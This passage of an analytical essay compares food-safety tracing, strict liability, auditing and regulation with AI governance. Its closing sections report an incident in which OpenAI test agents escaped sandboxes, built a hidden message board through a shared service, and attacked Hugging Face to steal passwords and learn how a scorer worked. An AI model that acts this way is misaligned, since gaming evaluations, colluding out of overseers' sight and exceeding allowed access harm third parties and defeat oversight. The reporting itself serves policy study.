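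The clearinghouse, which is untested, would do some of what PulseNet does. But Mehta designed it for systems that developers use internally, and its reports would come mainly from testers and researchers, so it wouldn't receive complaints from the public. PulseNet's shared fingerprint may be the hardest part to copy. It lets two laboratories recognise the same strain without knowing its source, whereas two people who complain about different apps have no way to tell that both apps use the same model.

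### Tracing one bad answer

Suppose a cooking app tells a user to preserve green beans by boiling the sealed jars for 20 minutes. The botulism spores survive, and the user is hospitalized. Doctors must report botulism, and a health official who interviews the patient learns about the beans and then the app.

If the patient saved the conversation, the official can show it to the app's maker. A watermark would add little, since the patient already knows which app gave the advice. The maker's logs may show which model answered, but if the app automatically switched to the newest version, the old one may be impossible to identify unless someone recorded its hash. Suppose the hash leads to a fine-tuned model that an anonymous user posted on a sharing site, on a page that names the open-weight model it came from.

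Investigators here have an advantage over those who trace lettuce, because they can test the original model with the same question. If it correctly answers that beans need pressure canning at a higher temperature, the fault must have entered during fine-tuning. The anonymous user trained the model on 50,000 cooking answers generated by some other model, kept no record of which one, and doesn't reply to messages, so the trace ends there. The original developer can truthfully say that its product gave the right answer, and nobody can check whether the unknown model is giving the same wrong advice elsewhere.

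Tracing forward fails at the same link, because the sharing site can count downloads but usually doesn't know which apps use the model. Other cooks may be getting the same advice from other apps, and the official can publish a warning but can't send it to the right people. California's reporting law wouldn't help, since it covers only large developers and catastrophic risks.

The FDA's rule on transformation suggests a partial remedy. A processor that mixes lots of lettuce must assign a new code and keep a record of the old ones. A similar rule could require anyone who publishes a modified model to record the hash of its parent and the source of any generated training data. Sharing sites could refuse uploads without those entries, and app makers could log the model's hash with each answer. These records would make models easier to trace when people are honest but careless, which is probably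 the usual case. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could still enter a false parent, though provenance tests like Nikolić and colleagues' would sometimes detect this.

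## Court records on strict liability

Once investigators have traced an illness to a company, the patient can sue it under strict liability, without having to prove that anyone was careless. The rule grew out of cases about food that buyers could not check. American courts now also apply it to cars, ladders and toys, and some legislators want to extend it to AI.

### From canned tongue to all products

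In June 1912 the owners of a Seattle restaurant bought a sealed carton of cooked tongue, prepared by the large meat packer Armour, from a grocer. A customer ate some, fell ill from a foul substance in the middle of the carton and denounced the restaurant in front of other diners. The owners sued Armour for their lost business, although buyers could usually sue only the firm that had sold to them directly. Washington's supreme court allowed the suit in *Mazetti v. Armour* (1913), reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Implied Warranty*. The judges reasoned that once the meat left the factory, nobody could examine it except by "the test of eating". They concluded that a food maker implicitly promised that its sealed goods were wholesome, and that anyone harmed in the ordinary course of trade could hold it to that promise.

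A 1927 Mississippi case in the same CALI chapter shows how little a plaintiff had to prove. A woman drank from a bottle of Coca-Cola that a friend had bought for her and that contained about a tablespoon of broken glass. The court asked whether the glass was in the bottle when it left the factory, whether she had obtained the drink rightfully and whether the glass had injured her. It upheld her award of $2,500 without asking how careful the bottler had been.

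Makers of other goods were still generally liable only if they had been negligent. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a waitress whose hand was badly cut when a bottle exploded in it. The glassmaker tested about one new bottle in 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, nine times the normal pressure, but the bottler did not repeat the test on bottles it reused. Most of the judges let the jury infer negligence from the explosion itself.

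In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor agreed that the injured waitress should win but thought that inferring negligence was a roundabout way to get there. California already made it a crime to sell adulterated food, without proof of fault, and he saw no reason to protect people from bad food but not from other dangerous products. He argued that manufacturers could foresee hazards and spread the cost of injuries through insurance and prices, while an injured customer knew too little about the factory to challenge the manufacturer's evidence of care. In 1963 Traynor wrote the *Greenman* opinion, a case about a power tool, which made this view California law.

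Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* then spread strict liability to other states. According to *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025), the drafts of 1961 and 1962 covered only food and products for intimate bodily use. The final version covered any product sold in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous, even if the seller had taken "all possible care" (quoted in Cantu, *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*). William Prosser, who led the drafting, cited forty cases as proof that courts were already moving this way. Two decades later, the legal scholar George Priest checked them and found three that clearly supported strict liability and five that possibly did. Even so, fourteen states adopted the section within three years, and about three times as many had done so after a decade.

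Pushaw defends Priest's further claim, which other scholars dispute, that the drafters were thinking only of manufacturing defects. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from the rest, such as a bottle with bits of glass inside. A design defect is present in every unit, so a jury can't find it by comparing the product with a good one. An AI company's customers all use the same copy of a model, or identical copies, so most AI cases are design cases.

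### What a consumer expects to find

Section 402A measures danger by what an ordinary buyer would expect. Lumen Learning, an educational publisher, quotes examples from the official comment. Good whiskey isn't defective just because it makes people drunk, and good butter isn't defective just because it contributes to heart disease, but whiskey containing fuel oil and butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil are defective.

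Bones in food have caused the most argument. For more than fifty years, California diners who choked on a bone in a chicken pie could not recover damages, because the bone was natural to the dish. After Jack Clark swallowed a one-inch bone in a chicken enchilada, the Supreme Court of California adopted a test based on the customer's reasonable expectations in *Mexicali Rose v. Superior Court* (1992), but it kept part of the old rule. Diners hurt by something natural to the dish could sue only for careless preparation, while strict liability remained available for foreign objects such as glass or wire. Ohio's highest court went further in the restaurant's favour in 2024, in a negligence case about a bone in a "boneless" chicken wing. Court News Ohio's *Restaurant Not Responsible for Injury From Bone in Boneless Wing* reports that the lower court had found it common sense for diners to expect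 bone fragments in meat.

Bacteria are hard to classify as either natural to food or adulteration, since *Salmonella* is common on raw chicken and most cooks know it. Buzby and Frenzen (1999) concluded in *Food Safety and Product Liability* that this uncertainty keeps the courts from dealing well with food poisoning.

Many courts found the consumer expectations test too vague for complicated designs, because few buyers know exactly how a car should behave in a crash. Under the *Restatement (Third)* of 1998, courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and plaintiffs must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The *Restatement* kept the older test for ingredients in food. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, found that about half the states had abolished or restricted that test for designs. She wants to restore it alongside the newer test,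 partly because the newer one comes close to negligence and revives the obstacles that strict liability was meant to remove. An AI user who had to prove an alternative design would need experts who understood how the developer trained the model.

### Managers in the dock

The adulteration law that impressed Traynor also applies to individuals. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and wrote to him. When they returned in March 1972, conditions were better but some food was still contaminated. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

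The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). The government had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and didn't, not that he had personally done anything wrong or known about the contaminated lots. A manager can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct a violation, but the Court expected food executives to show a high degree of foresight and vigilance.

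A strict liability offense can now bring up to a year in prison. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company behind a large *Salmonella* outbreak in 2010, each received three months, although the government accepted that nobody at the company had known the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Long sentences require dishonesty, as in the case of Stewart Parnell, whose Peanut Corporation of America shipped contaminated peanut products with false safety certificates. He received 28 years in 2015 for fraud, conspiracy and related crimes.

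No American AI law has an equivalent of *Park*. The penalties in California's SB 53 fall on companies. A *Park* rule for AI executives would need to define a forbidden condition as concrete as rodents in a warehouse. It would also raise a new form of the powerlessness defence, since an executive might truthfully say that nobody in the industry knew how to stop a model from misbehaving, although the executive could still decline to release it.

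### Jury verdicts on food poisoning

Strict liability does not make food cases easy to win. *Product Liability and Microbial Foodborne Illness* (Buzby, Frenzen and Rasco, 2001), a study for the Department of Agriculture, examined 175 jury trials from 1988 to 1997. Plaintiffs won 55 of them (31%), and the median award to the winners was $25,560 in 1998 dollars. *Juries Award Higher Amounts for Severe Foodborne Illnesses* (Buzby and Frenzen, 2004) broke the results down by severity.

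| Outcome for the patient | Trials | Plaintiffs won | Average award, counting losses as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 6 | 67% | $183,053 |
| Hospitalized and survived | 60 | 32% | $44,713 |
| Milder illness | 109 | 29% | $32,563 |
| All | 175 | 31% | $41,888 |

Two awards made up 51% of the $7.3 million that winning plaintiffs received, so the averages overstate what a typical plaintiff could expect. Only six of the trials involved a death, too few to say much about such cases.

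Proving the cause of illness was the main difficulty. The USDA Economic Research Service reported that plaintiffs who named a specific germ or illness won 42% of the time, which implies a rate of about 21% for the others. Their average award was $82,333, compared with $4,554 for the others. More than half the lawsuits named no germ.

*Penalties for Foodborne Illness* (2015), a later and larger study from Virginia Tech, found much the same. It covered 511 jury trials between 1979 and 2014, of which plaintiffs won 34.8%, with a median award of $32,264. Plaintiffs did better when the patient was a child or the germ was known. They did worse when the defendant brought expert witnesses or was wealthy, though wealthy defendants paid more when they lost.

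These rates don't show how often a valid claim succeeds. The USDA Economic Research Service reports that lawyers suspect perhaps 95% of claims end in confidential settlements. Companies probably settle the strongest claims and let a jury decide those with a serious dispute about the cause or the damages.

### Why most illness never reaches court

Buzby and Frenzen estimated in 1999 that fewer than one in 10,000 cases of foodborne illness lead to litigation. Someone infected with *Listeria* may not fall ill until two to six weeks after the meal, and by then has eaten dozens of others. Most people with foodborne illness recover in days and never have a laboratory test. Those who learn the cause must pay lawyers and experts to pursue a modest sum. In a separate set of 294 claims, Buzby and Frenzen found that companies paid in 56% of cases, and the median payment was $2,000 before legal fees.

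If one illness in 10,000 reached court and brought the average award of $41,888, the company would pay about $4 per illness. The FDA valued preventing one illness from juice at roughly $25,000. The incentive to prevent illness is far stronger when investigators trace an outbreak. The 1993 Jack in the Box hamburger outbreak cost the chain an estimated $160 million in its first 18 months, more than $200,000 for each person who fell ill. However, a lawyer cited by the USDA Economic Research Service thinks lost business and bad publicity hurt such companies most.

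Studies comparing states with different liability laws disagree about whether the threat of lawsuits reduces illness. An economist using data from 1990 to 2000 found fewer reported illnesses where strict liability came with punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish. Bahalou Horeh, Elbakidze and Sant'Anna (2023), in *Foodborne illnesses and product liability in the U.S*, found more reported illnesses in such states between 1998 and 2018, and no reliable difference in hospital admissions or deaths. People who might be compensated may be more likely to report an illness. They might also take less care, though few people would risk food poisoning in the hope of a payout. The 2023 comparison depends on rule changes in only seven states and the District of Columbia, so the true effect could be in either direction.

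### When lawsuits work and when rules do

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that lawsuits work better than safety rules when companies know more than the regulator about the risks and what it would cost to reduce them, since the threat of paying damages leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Lawsuits are also cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone is hurt. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a suit because the harm is thinly spread, appears years later or is hard to trace. Shavell thought societies should usually combine the two.

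A company's limited ability to pay weakens strict liability most when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 0.1% to 0.05%. The expected harm falls from $10 million a year to $5 million, so the precaution is worth buying for society as a whole. But a firm with $2 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected payment falls only from $2 million a year to $1 million. The firm would skip the precaution, which costs it $3 million to save $1 million, even if it were strictly liable and every victim sued and won.

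The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $6 billion in assets. Even a firm that could pay the full $10 billion would skip it if it expected to escape liability more than 40% of the time, because its expected saving would then fall below $3 million. Compulsory insurance for the full amount could solve the problem of limited assets, since a fair premium would drop by $5 million for a firm that took the precaution. But the insurer must be able to check that the firm took it, so someone would still have to inspect the firm.

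Shavell's analysis gives reasons for both liability and regulation of food companies. A cannery knows its own machines best, which favors liability. But most of its victims never sue, and small producers can't pay the damages from a large outbreak, which favors regulation. Parnell's company filed for bankruptcy within weeks of its main recall.

AI developers also know far more than any regulator about their products. Investors value the largest developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, so those companies could pay for a $10 billion disaster, but a start-up that fine-tunes a model could not. No company could pay for a pandemic. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, by the estimate of the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. Regulation would also cost less than usual because few companies develop the strongest models. By Shavell's reasoning, lawsuits are suited to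 the ordinary harms of chatbots, such as bad advice that injures one identifiable person, and regulation to the catastrophic ones.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires, a definition close to the American test for food. For AI, a court must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data.

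The directive eases the burden of proof that defeated many food plaintiffs. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or its link to the harm, that the victim has shown to be likely. This rule would help someone whose illness might have come from any of twenty meals, or someone harmed by a model whose workings only the developer can examine.

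However, the directive excludes information, so a dangerous recipe in an e-book isn't a defective product. A company could argue that a chatbot's recipe is information too, and courts will have to decide. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a business that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in that software. A developer can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. AI companies will surely use this defence for behaviour they didn't predict. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the restaurant owners in *Mazetti* could not have claimed under it.

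The European Commission proposed a companion directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue for negligence, but abandoned it in 2025.

### Chatbots in court

The clearest early American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a case about a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after months of talking to characters on the app Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of his mother's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither question reached a jury.

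Her distinction is much easier to apply to food. Contamination is physically present in a jar of peanut butter, but a chatbot harms people mostly through what it writes, and a safer design would work by changing what it writes.

Claims over chatbots' false statements have had mixed results. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger C$812 after its chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that its answers could be wrong. A peanut butter company can't avoid strict liability by warning that its product may contain *Salmonella*, but chatbot users who have read warnings about errors may expect less.

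The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue in federal court over defective design, missing warnings, broken promises or unreasonably dangerous products. It would also stop developers from using contracts to waive these rights. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided that the developers publish technical details about the models. Congress has passed neither bill. In California, defendants have been unable to escape liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously since January 2026.

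### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the case rests on the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta did not use product liability. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

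Strict liability would have been awkward to apply because Section 402A covers only sellers, and the agents were being tested and OpenAI had not sold them to anyone. A public nuisance claim requires no sale, but in 2017 a California appeals court upheld one against three lead paint makers only because they had promoted the paint for homes while knowing the danger. That probably explains why the state stresses that OpenAI ignored warning signs and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

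California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged practices. If the court counted only the 80 incidents as violations, the penalties for the two OpenAI defendants would total $400,000. The court may count violations differently, but the order the state seeks to change how OpenAI works matters more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

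### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law is too lenient on AI developers. A plaintiff has to name a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, and if nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, there may be no such precaution. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for the harm anyway, so it would have a reason to fund research into better precautions or to delay a release. Weil argues that courts could impose strict liability without new legislation by treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives.

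In Shavell's analysis, strict liability alone fails for disasters that no one could pay for. Weil proposes collecting the money early, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have turned out much worse. Suppose a model causes an accident costing $10 million, and one in 10,000 such accidents would grow into a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Each accident then carries about $100 million of expected harm, for which no court could collect damages after the catastrophe. Weil would add roughly that amount to the $10 million, so that the developer faces the full risk while still solvent. He would also require insurance.

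In American law, punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that his version would need a change in the law. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and in 2007 that juries may not use them to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. The $100 million award in the example would be ten times the compensation, for harm that other people could have suffered but did not. Congress could create a separate fine that avoided some of these limits, but the regulator would still have to defend the estimate of one in 10,000. Food safety officials can estimate how many people a contaminated batch will make ill because they have data on thousands of outbreaks. No one has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and a tenfold change in the estimate would change the damages tenfold.

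Other objections concern the whole approach. Courts usually reserve the rule on abnormally dangerous activities for things few people do, and chatbots are in everyday use, though few companies train the largest models. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, argued in 2025 for protecting developers from tort suits if they met safety standards set by private bodies, because he expected courts to be slow and unpredictable. Legal researchers at RAND, an American research institute, concluded in 2024 that existing tort law already exposes developers to substantial liability and that following the industry's best safety practices would reduce it. This conclusion weakens the case for a new regime, but it also supports Weil's complaint about negligence, since a company can follow the industry's best practices and still cause a disaster if those practices are inadequate.

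### When the user directs the harm

Someone who eats peanut butter contaminated with *Salmonella* did not expect the contamination, but someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers gets the help they requested. The model is therefore not defective under the consumer expectations test, because it met its user's expectations and the victim never used it. California has let bystanders sue under strict liability since 1969, but they still have to show that the product was defective.

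Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued a manufacturer of ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer used in the bomb, arguing that additives could have made it harder to explode. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998 because the fertilizer met the expectations of its ordinary buyers, who were farmers, and because the bomber's crime broke the chain of causation between the manufacturer and the deaths. But in 2003 a federal judge allowed claims against Boeing to proceed over cockpit doors that hijackers had been able to force open on 11 September 2001, because a hijacking was a foreseeable danger for an aircraft designer.

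The test that weighs risk against benefit is better suited to cases involving hostile users, because the court considers whether a safer design was available. A plaintiff could point to Anthropic's classifiers, which stopped most jailbreaks in tests while refusing few additional ordinary requests. A developer that released a comparable model would have to explain why it had no similar safeguard. For an open-weight model, the alternative design would have to remain effective after release, as filtering the training data might. The developer could also argue that the attacker would have got the same help from a rival's model, since a claim fails if the harm would have happened anyway.

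In some cases, the user did not want to hurt anyone else. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI responded that he had misused the product by breaking its terms and bypassing its safeguards. In many states, misuse is not a defence if the company could have foreseen it. A company that builds safeguards for teenagers in distress has foreseen that some will try to get past them.

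An AI agent may also cause harm that its user didn't direct, such as breaking into another company's systems while doing an ordinary task. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would make developers strictly liable to people who weren't using the model if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and the user neither intended nor could have anticipated it. An intentional attacker would remain responsible for the attack. Liability would depend on the model's conduct rather than on a defect, much as the law holds an employer liable for an employee's accident.

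In the cases that still depend on foreseeability, a developer's own documents may be the best evidence against it. A company whose published safety framework describes how hackers could use its models will struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen this. That helps victims, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to cut the frankest parts of the framework before publication.

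## Case reports of failure under existing rules

Lawsuits and outbreak reports can show step by step how a safety system failed in a particular case, because investigators can read a company's records and question its staff. They can't show how often that kind of failure happens, because investigators go to the plant whose food made people ill and rarely to plants with the same faults where nobody fell ill. If auditors gave top marks to nine plants in ten, and the marks had no relation to safety, about nine outbreaks in ten would still come from plants with top marks. An outbreak at a highly rated plant therefore shows that a good rating can be wrong, but not that ratings are usually wrong.

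### High marks from private auditors

Peanut Corporation of America made peanut paste and peanut butter for other manufacturers at a plant in Blakely, Georgia. In 2008 and 2009, *Salmonella* from its products sickened 714 people in 46 states and may have contributed to nine deaths. More than 360 companies recalled over 3,900 products containing its peanuts.

No federal rule then required a peanut butter plant to write a hazard plan. The FDA had not visited the plant since 2001 and relied on Georgia's agriculture department, whose inspectors noted only minor violations in October 2008. Tests commissioned by the company had found *Salmonella* about a dozen times in the previous two years. The company shipped the food anyway, in some cases after a second test came back clean. A clean second test is weak evidence that food is safe when contamination is rare and unevenly spread. No law required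 the company to tell the government about the positive results, because the 24-hour reporting duty began only in September 2009.

Large customers such as Kellogg relied on private audits. In March 2008 an auditor from the American Institute of Baking spent less than a day at the plant, which processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. The plant's owner knew he was coming and was paying for the visit. He was an expert in fresh produce and didn't know that peanuts readily carry *Salmonella*. He rated the plant "superior". Nestlé had sent its own auditors to two of the owner's plants, in 2002 and 2006, and rejected it as a supplier both times.

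Jensen Farms, a family business in Colorado, grew and packed cantaloupes. In 2011 *Listeria* on its melons made 147 people ill in 28 states and killed 33, one of the highest death tolls of any American food outbreak. On 25 July, six days before the first patient fell ill, a subcontractor of the auditing firm PrimusLabs scored the packing shed at 96% and rated it "superior". The auditor had noted that the wash water contained no disinfectant. FDA guidance recommended one, but the guidance was not binding and the audit did not require farms to follow it. FDA investigators later found *Listeria* on washing equipment that was designed for potatoes and hard to clean. The agency had never inspected the farm before the outbreak, and it did not issue binding rules for fresh produce until 2015.

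Buyers wanted both audits as reassurance about a supplier, but the suppliers paid for them. An auditor who gives a supplier a low score risks losing its business. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied a similar arrangement among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a randomised trial published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories in the trial, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not, and the factories they audited polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the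 change in payment alone. An AI evaluator who takes no fee may still have a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses who gets access.

Neither food auditor was required to warn the government. In 2011 Congress created a program to accredit private auditors of foreign food plants. These auditors must tell the FDA immediately if they find a condition that could cause a serious risk to public health, but the program still does not cover American plants.

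### Sixty-nine violations at Boar's Head

Boar's Head, a large maker of sliced meats, had far more supervision at its plant in Jarratt, Virginia. The plant held a grant of inspection and had a hazard plan, and inspectors came every day, most of them state employees working for FSIS under a cooperative agreement. In 2024, *Listeria* from the plant's liverwurst made 61 people ill in 19 states. Sixty were hospitalized and ten died.

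Inspectors recorded 69 violations at the Boar's Head plant in the year before it closed, including mould, insects and old meat residue on equipment. That number means little alone, since inspectors at a large plant carry out hundreds of checks a year. But an FSIS review had found major deficiencies in 2022. The plant corrected each fault and kept operating, but the same kinds of fault came back. FSIS suspended inspection on 31 July 2024, after laboratories matched the plant's liverwurst to the outbreak. Boar's Head recalled more than seven million pounds of meat and then closed the plant.

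FSIS could have stopped production at Jarratt much earlier, but did not until people had died. No fixed number of violations triggers a suspension. An official has to decide that a series of small faults amounts to a failed system, and then defend that decision against a company that has fixed each fault.

### Melamine and the protein test

Chinese dairies judged the milk they bought partly by its protein content. Laboratories usually estimated this with a standard test that measures nitrogen and multiplies the result by 6.38, because milk protein is about 16% nitrogen. Melamine, an industrial chemical used to make plastics, is two-thirds nitrogen, so one gram registers as about 4.25 grams of protein (0.667 × 6.38). If a trader adds a litre of water to five litres of milk that contains 30 grams of protein per litre, the protein falls to 25 grams per litre. Adding about 1.2 grams of melamine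 per litre brings the reading back to 30.

In 2008, infant formula made from milk containing melamine harmed about 294,000 children in China, many of whom developed kidney stones, and killed six. Chinese law already banned harmful additions to food, but routine tests did not cover melamine. The authorities had also exempted the largest producer, Sanlu, from government quality inspections as a trusted brand. Regulators had some reason to consider melamine a risk, since its presence in Chinese wheat gluten had killed cats and dogs in the United States a year earlier.

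Parents had been complaining to Sanlu since December 2007. The company's tests confirmed melamine at the start of August 2008, and it told the city government, which did not pass the news on for over a month. The public learned of the contamination in September, after Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company that held shares in Sanlu, told its own government and New Zealand contacted the Chinese government.

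Hazard plans work badly against fraud of this kind, because the person adding the chemical picks one that the test won't catch. *Foodborne illness outbreaks attributed to chemical hazards in the United States, 2011–2025* describes a similar case from 2023, in which American children ate cinnamon applesauce contaminated with lead chromate. The lead reached more than 600 times the FDA's action level. Health officials in North Carolina found the contamination only because several children already had high levels of lead in their blood. The FDA's rule on deliberate contamination, then seven years old, covers attacks meant to cause mass harm, not fraud.

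### Tara flour and self-declared safety

In the spring of 2022 the meal delivery company Daily Harvest began selling frozen lentil and leek crumbles. Customers soon reported stomach pain, jaundice and other signs of liver trouble, and the company recalled the product in June. By October the FDA had received 393 reports from 39 states, including 133 hospitalizations and no deaths, according to *Recent Use of Novel Data Streams During Foodborne Illness Cluster Investigations*. The company named tara flour, a protein powder made from the seeds of a South American tree, as a possible cause. Laboratory tests of the crumbles found nothing significant. FDA (2024) says it has found no evidence that the flour caused the outbreak, but it also concluded that there was not enough data to call the flour safe. It therefore classed tara flour as an unapproved additive, which makes any food containing it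 adulterated.

The FDA reached that conclusion almost two years after the recall, because food companies don't need its permission for every new ingredient. When Congress required approval for additives in 1958, it exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, with salt, pepper and vinegar in mind. A company can decide for itself that the exemption applies to a substance it wants to use. In 1997 the FDA proposed a system for companies to notify it voluntarily of such decisions, which it finalised in 2016. If the agency replies that the evidence is inadequate, the company can withdraw its notice and continue selling.

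*Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* reports that companies filed 756 such notices between 2000 and 2022 but only ten petitions for approval of a new additive. The FDA evaluates the notices it receives, so the article goes too far in describing the 756 substances as not reviewed by the agency. The larger gap is the ingredients for which the FDA never received a notice, which experts estimate at around 1,000.

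Nobody had filed a notice for tara flour. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* reports that the manufacturer had privately judged the flour safe, based on its use in South America and a six-week study in rats. But the food poisoning lawyer Bill Marler notes in *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (Marler Blog, 2026) that the FDA asked Daily Harvest for records of such a judgement and received none. His firm represented 339 of the people who fell ill, nearly forty of whom lost a gallbladder. If the FDA's account is right, there may have been no self-assessment at all, rather than a poor one.

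On 11 August 2026 the FDA proposed making the notices compulsory, citing tara flour as one example. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) explains that the proposal would do little to restrict sales, since a company could sell an ingredient before filing and throughout the FDA's review. Failing to file would not make the food illegal, and would only move the ingredient up the agency's list for later investigation. For ingredients already on sale, companies would have a year to send a short form, which need not include safety evidence. The duty to file full notices would begin about 20 months after a final rule, and Marler expects it to begin in 2029 at the earliest.

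He supports the proposal but thinks it would not have kept the crumbles off the market. Industry lawyers agree on that point. Harrison and Smith (2026), in *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule*, argue that careful companies will file notices while those with the weakest evidence will not, and that the FDA can't penalise a company for not filing until it discovers the ingredient some other way. They also consider it an open question whether the FDA has the legal authority to issue the rule, since it conceded in 2016 that it had no express power to require notices.

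Comments close on 9 December 2026. Heidi Overton, the nominee to lead the FDA, has said that the agency needs more support to run a compulsory system (Zimmerman, 2026, *RFK Jr's food policy priorities need more resources to implement*). In November, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a state bill that would have made companies disclose the ingredients they had declared safe themselves (Post-Journal, 2026, *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill*).

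### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a weakness and had to exploit the weakness to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be exploited. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

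Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another through an internal service for installing software that all the sandboxes shared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They used login details exposed online and previously unreported flaws to run commands on its servers and take passwords and a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model.

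METR and OpenAI explain the motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the automatic scorer to check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. It concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any score. As with the watered milk, a test created the reason to cheat, although the milk traders profited from cheating.

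OpenAI had several controls that might have prevented the attack. It had tested the sandbox, but the software service inside it had unknown flaws. It had left off the safeguards it uses on its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later found that the ChatGPT settings and instructions can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran automated monitors of models' written reasoning on most of its internal coding work, but not on this evaluation. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI has since improved it with knowledge of the incident.

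People at OpenAI had seen warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared software service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The people in charge of the repair didn't know what the message board meant. Tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

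PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that Hugging Face found and stopped the attack on its systems and made it public on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were already inside its research computers. The company connected the two events the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

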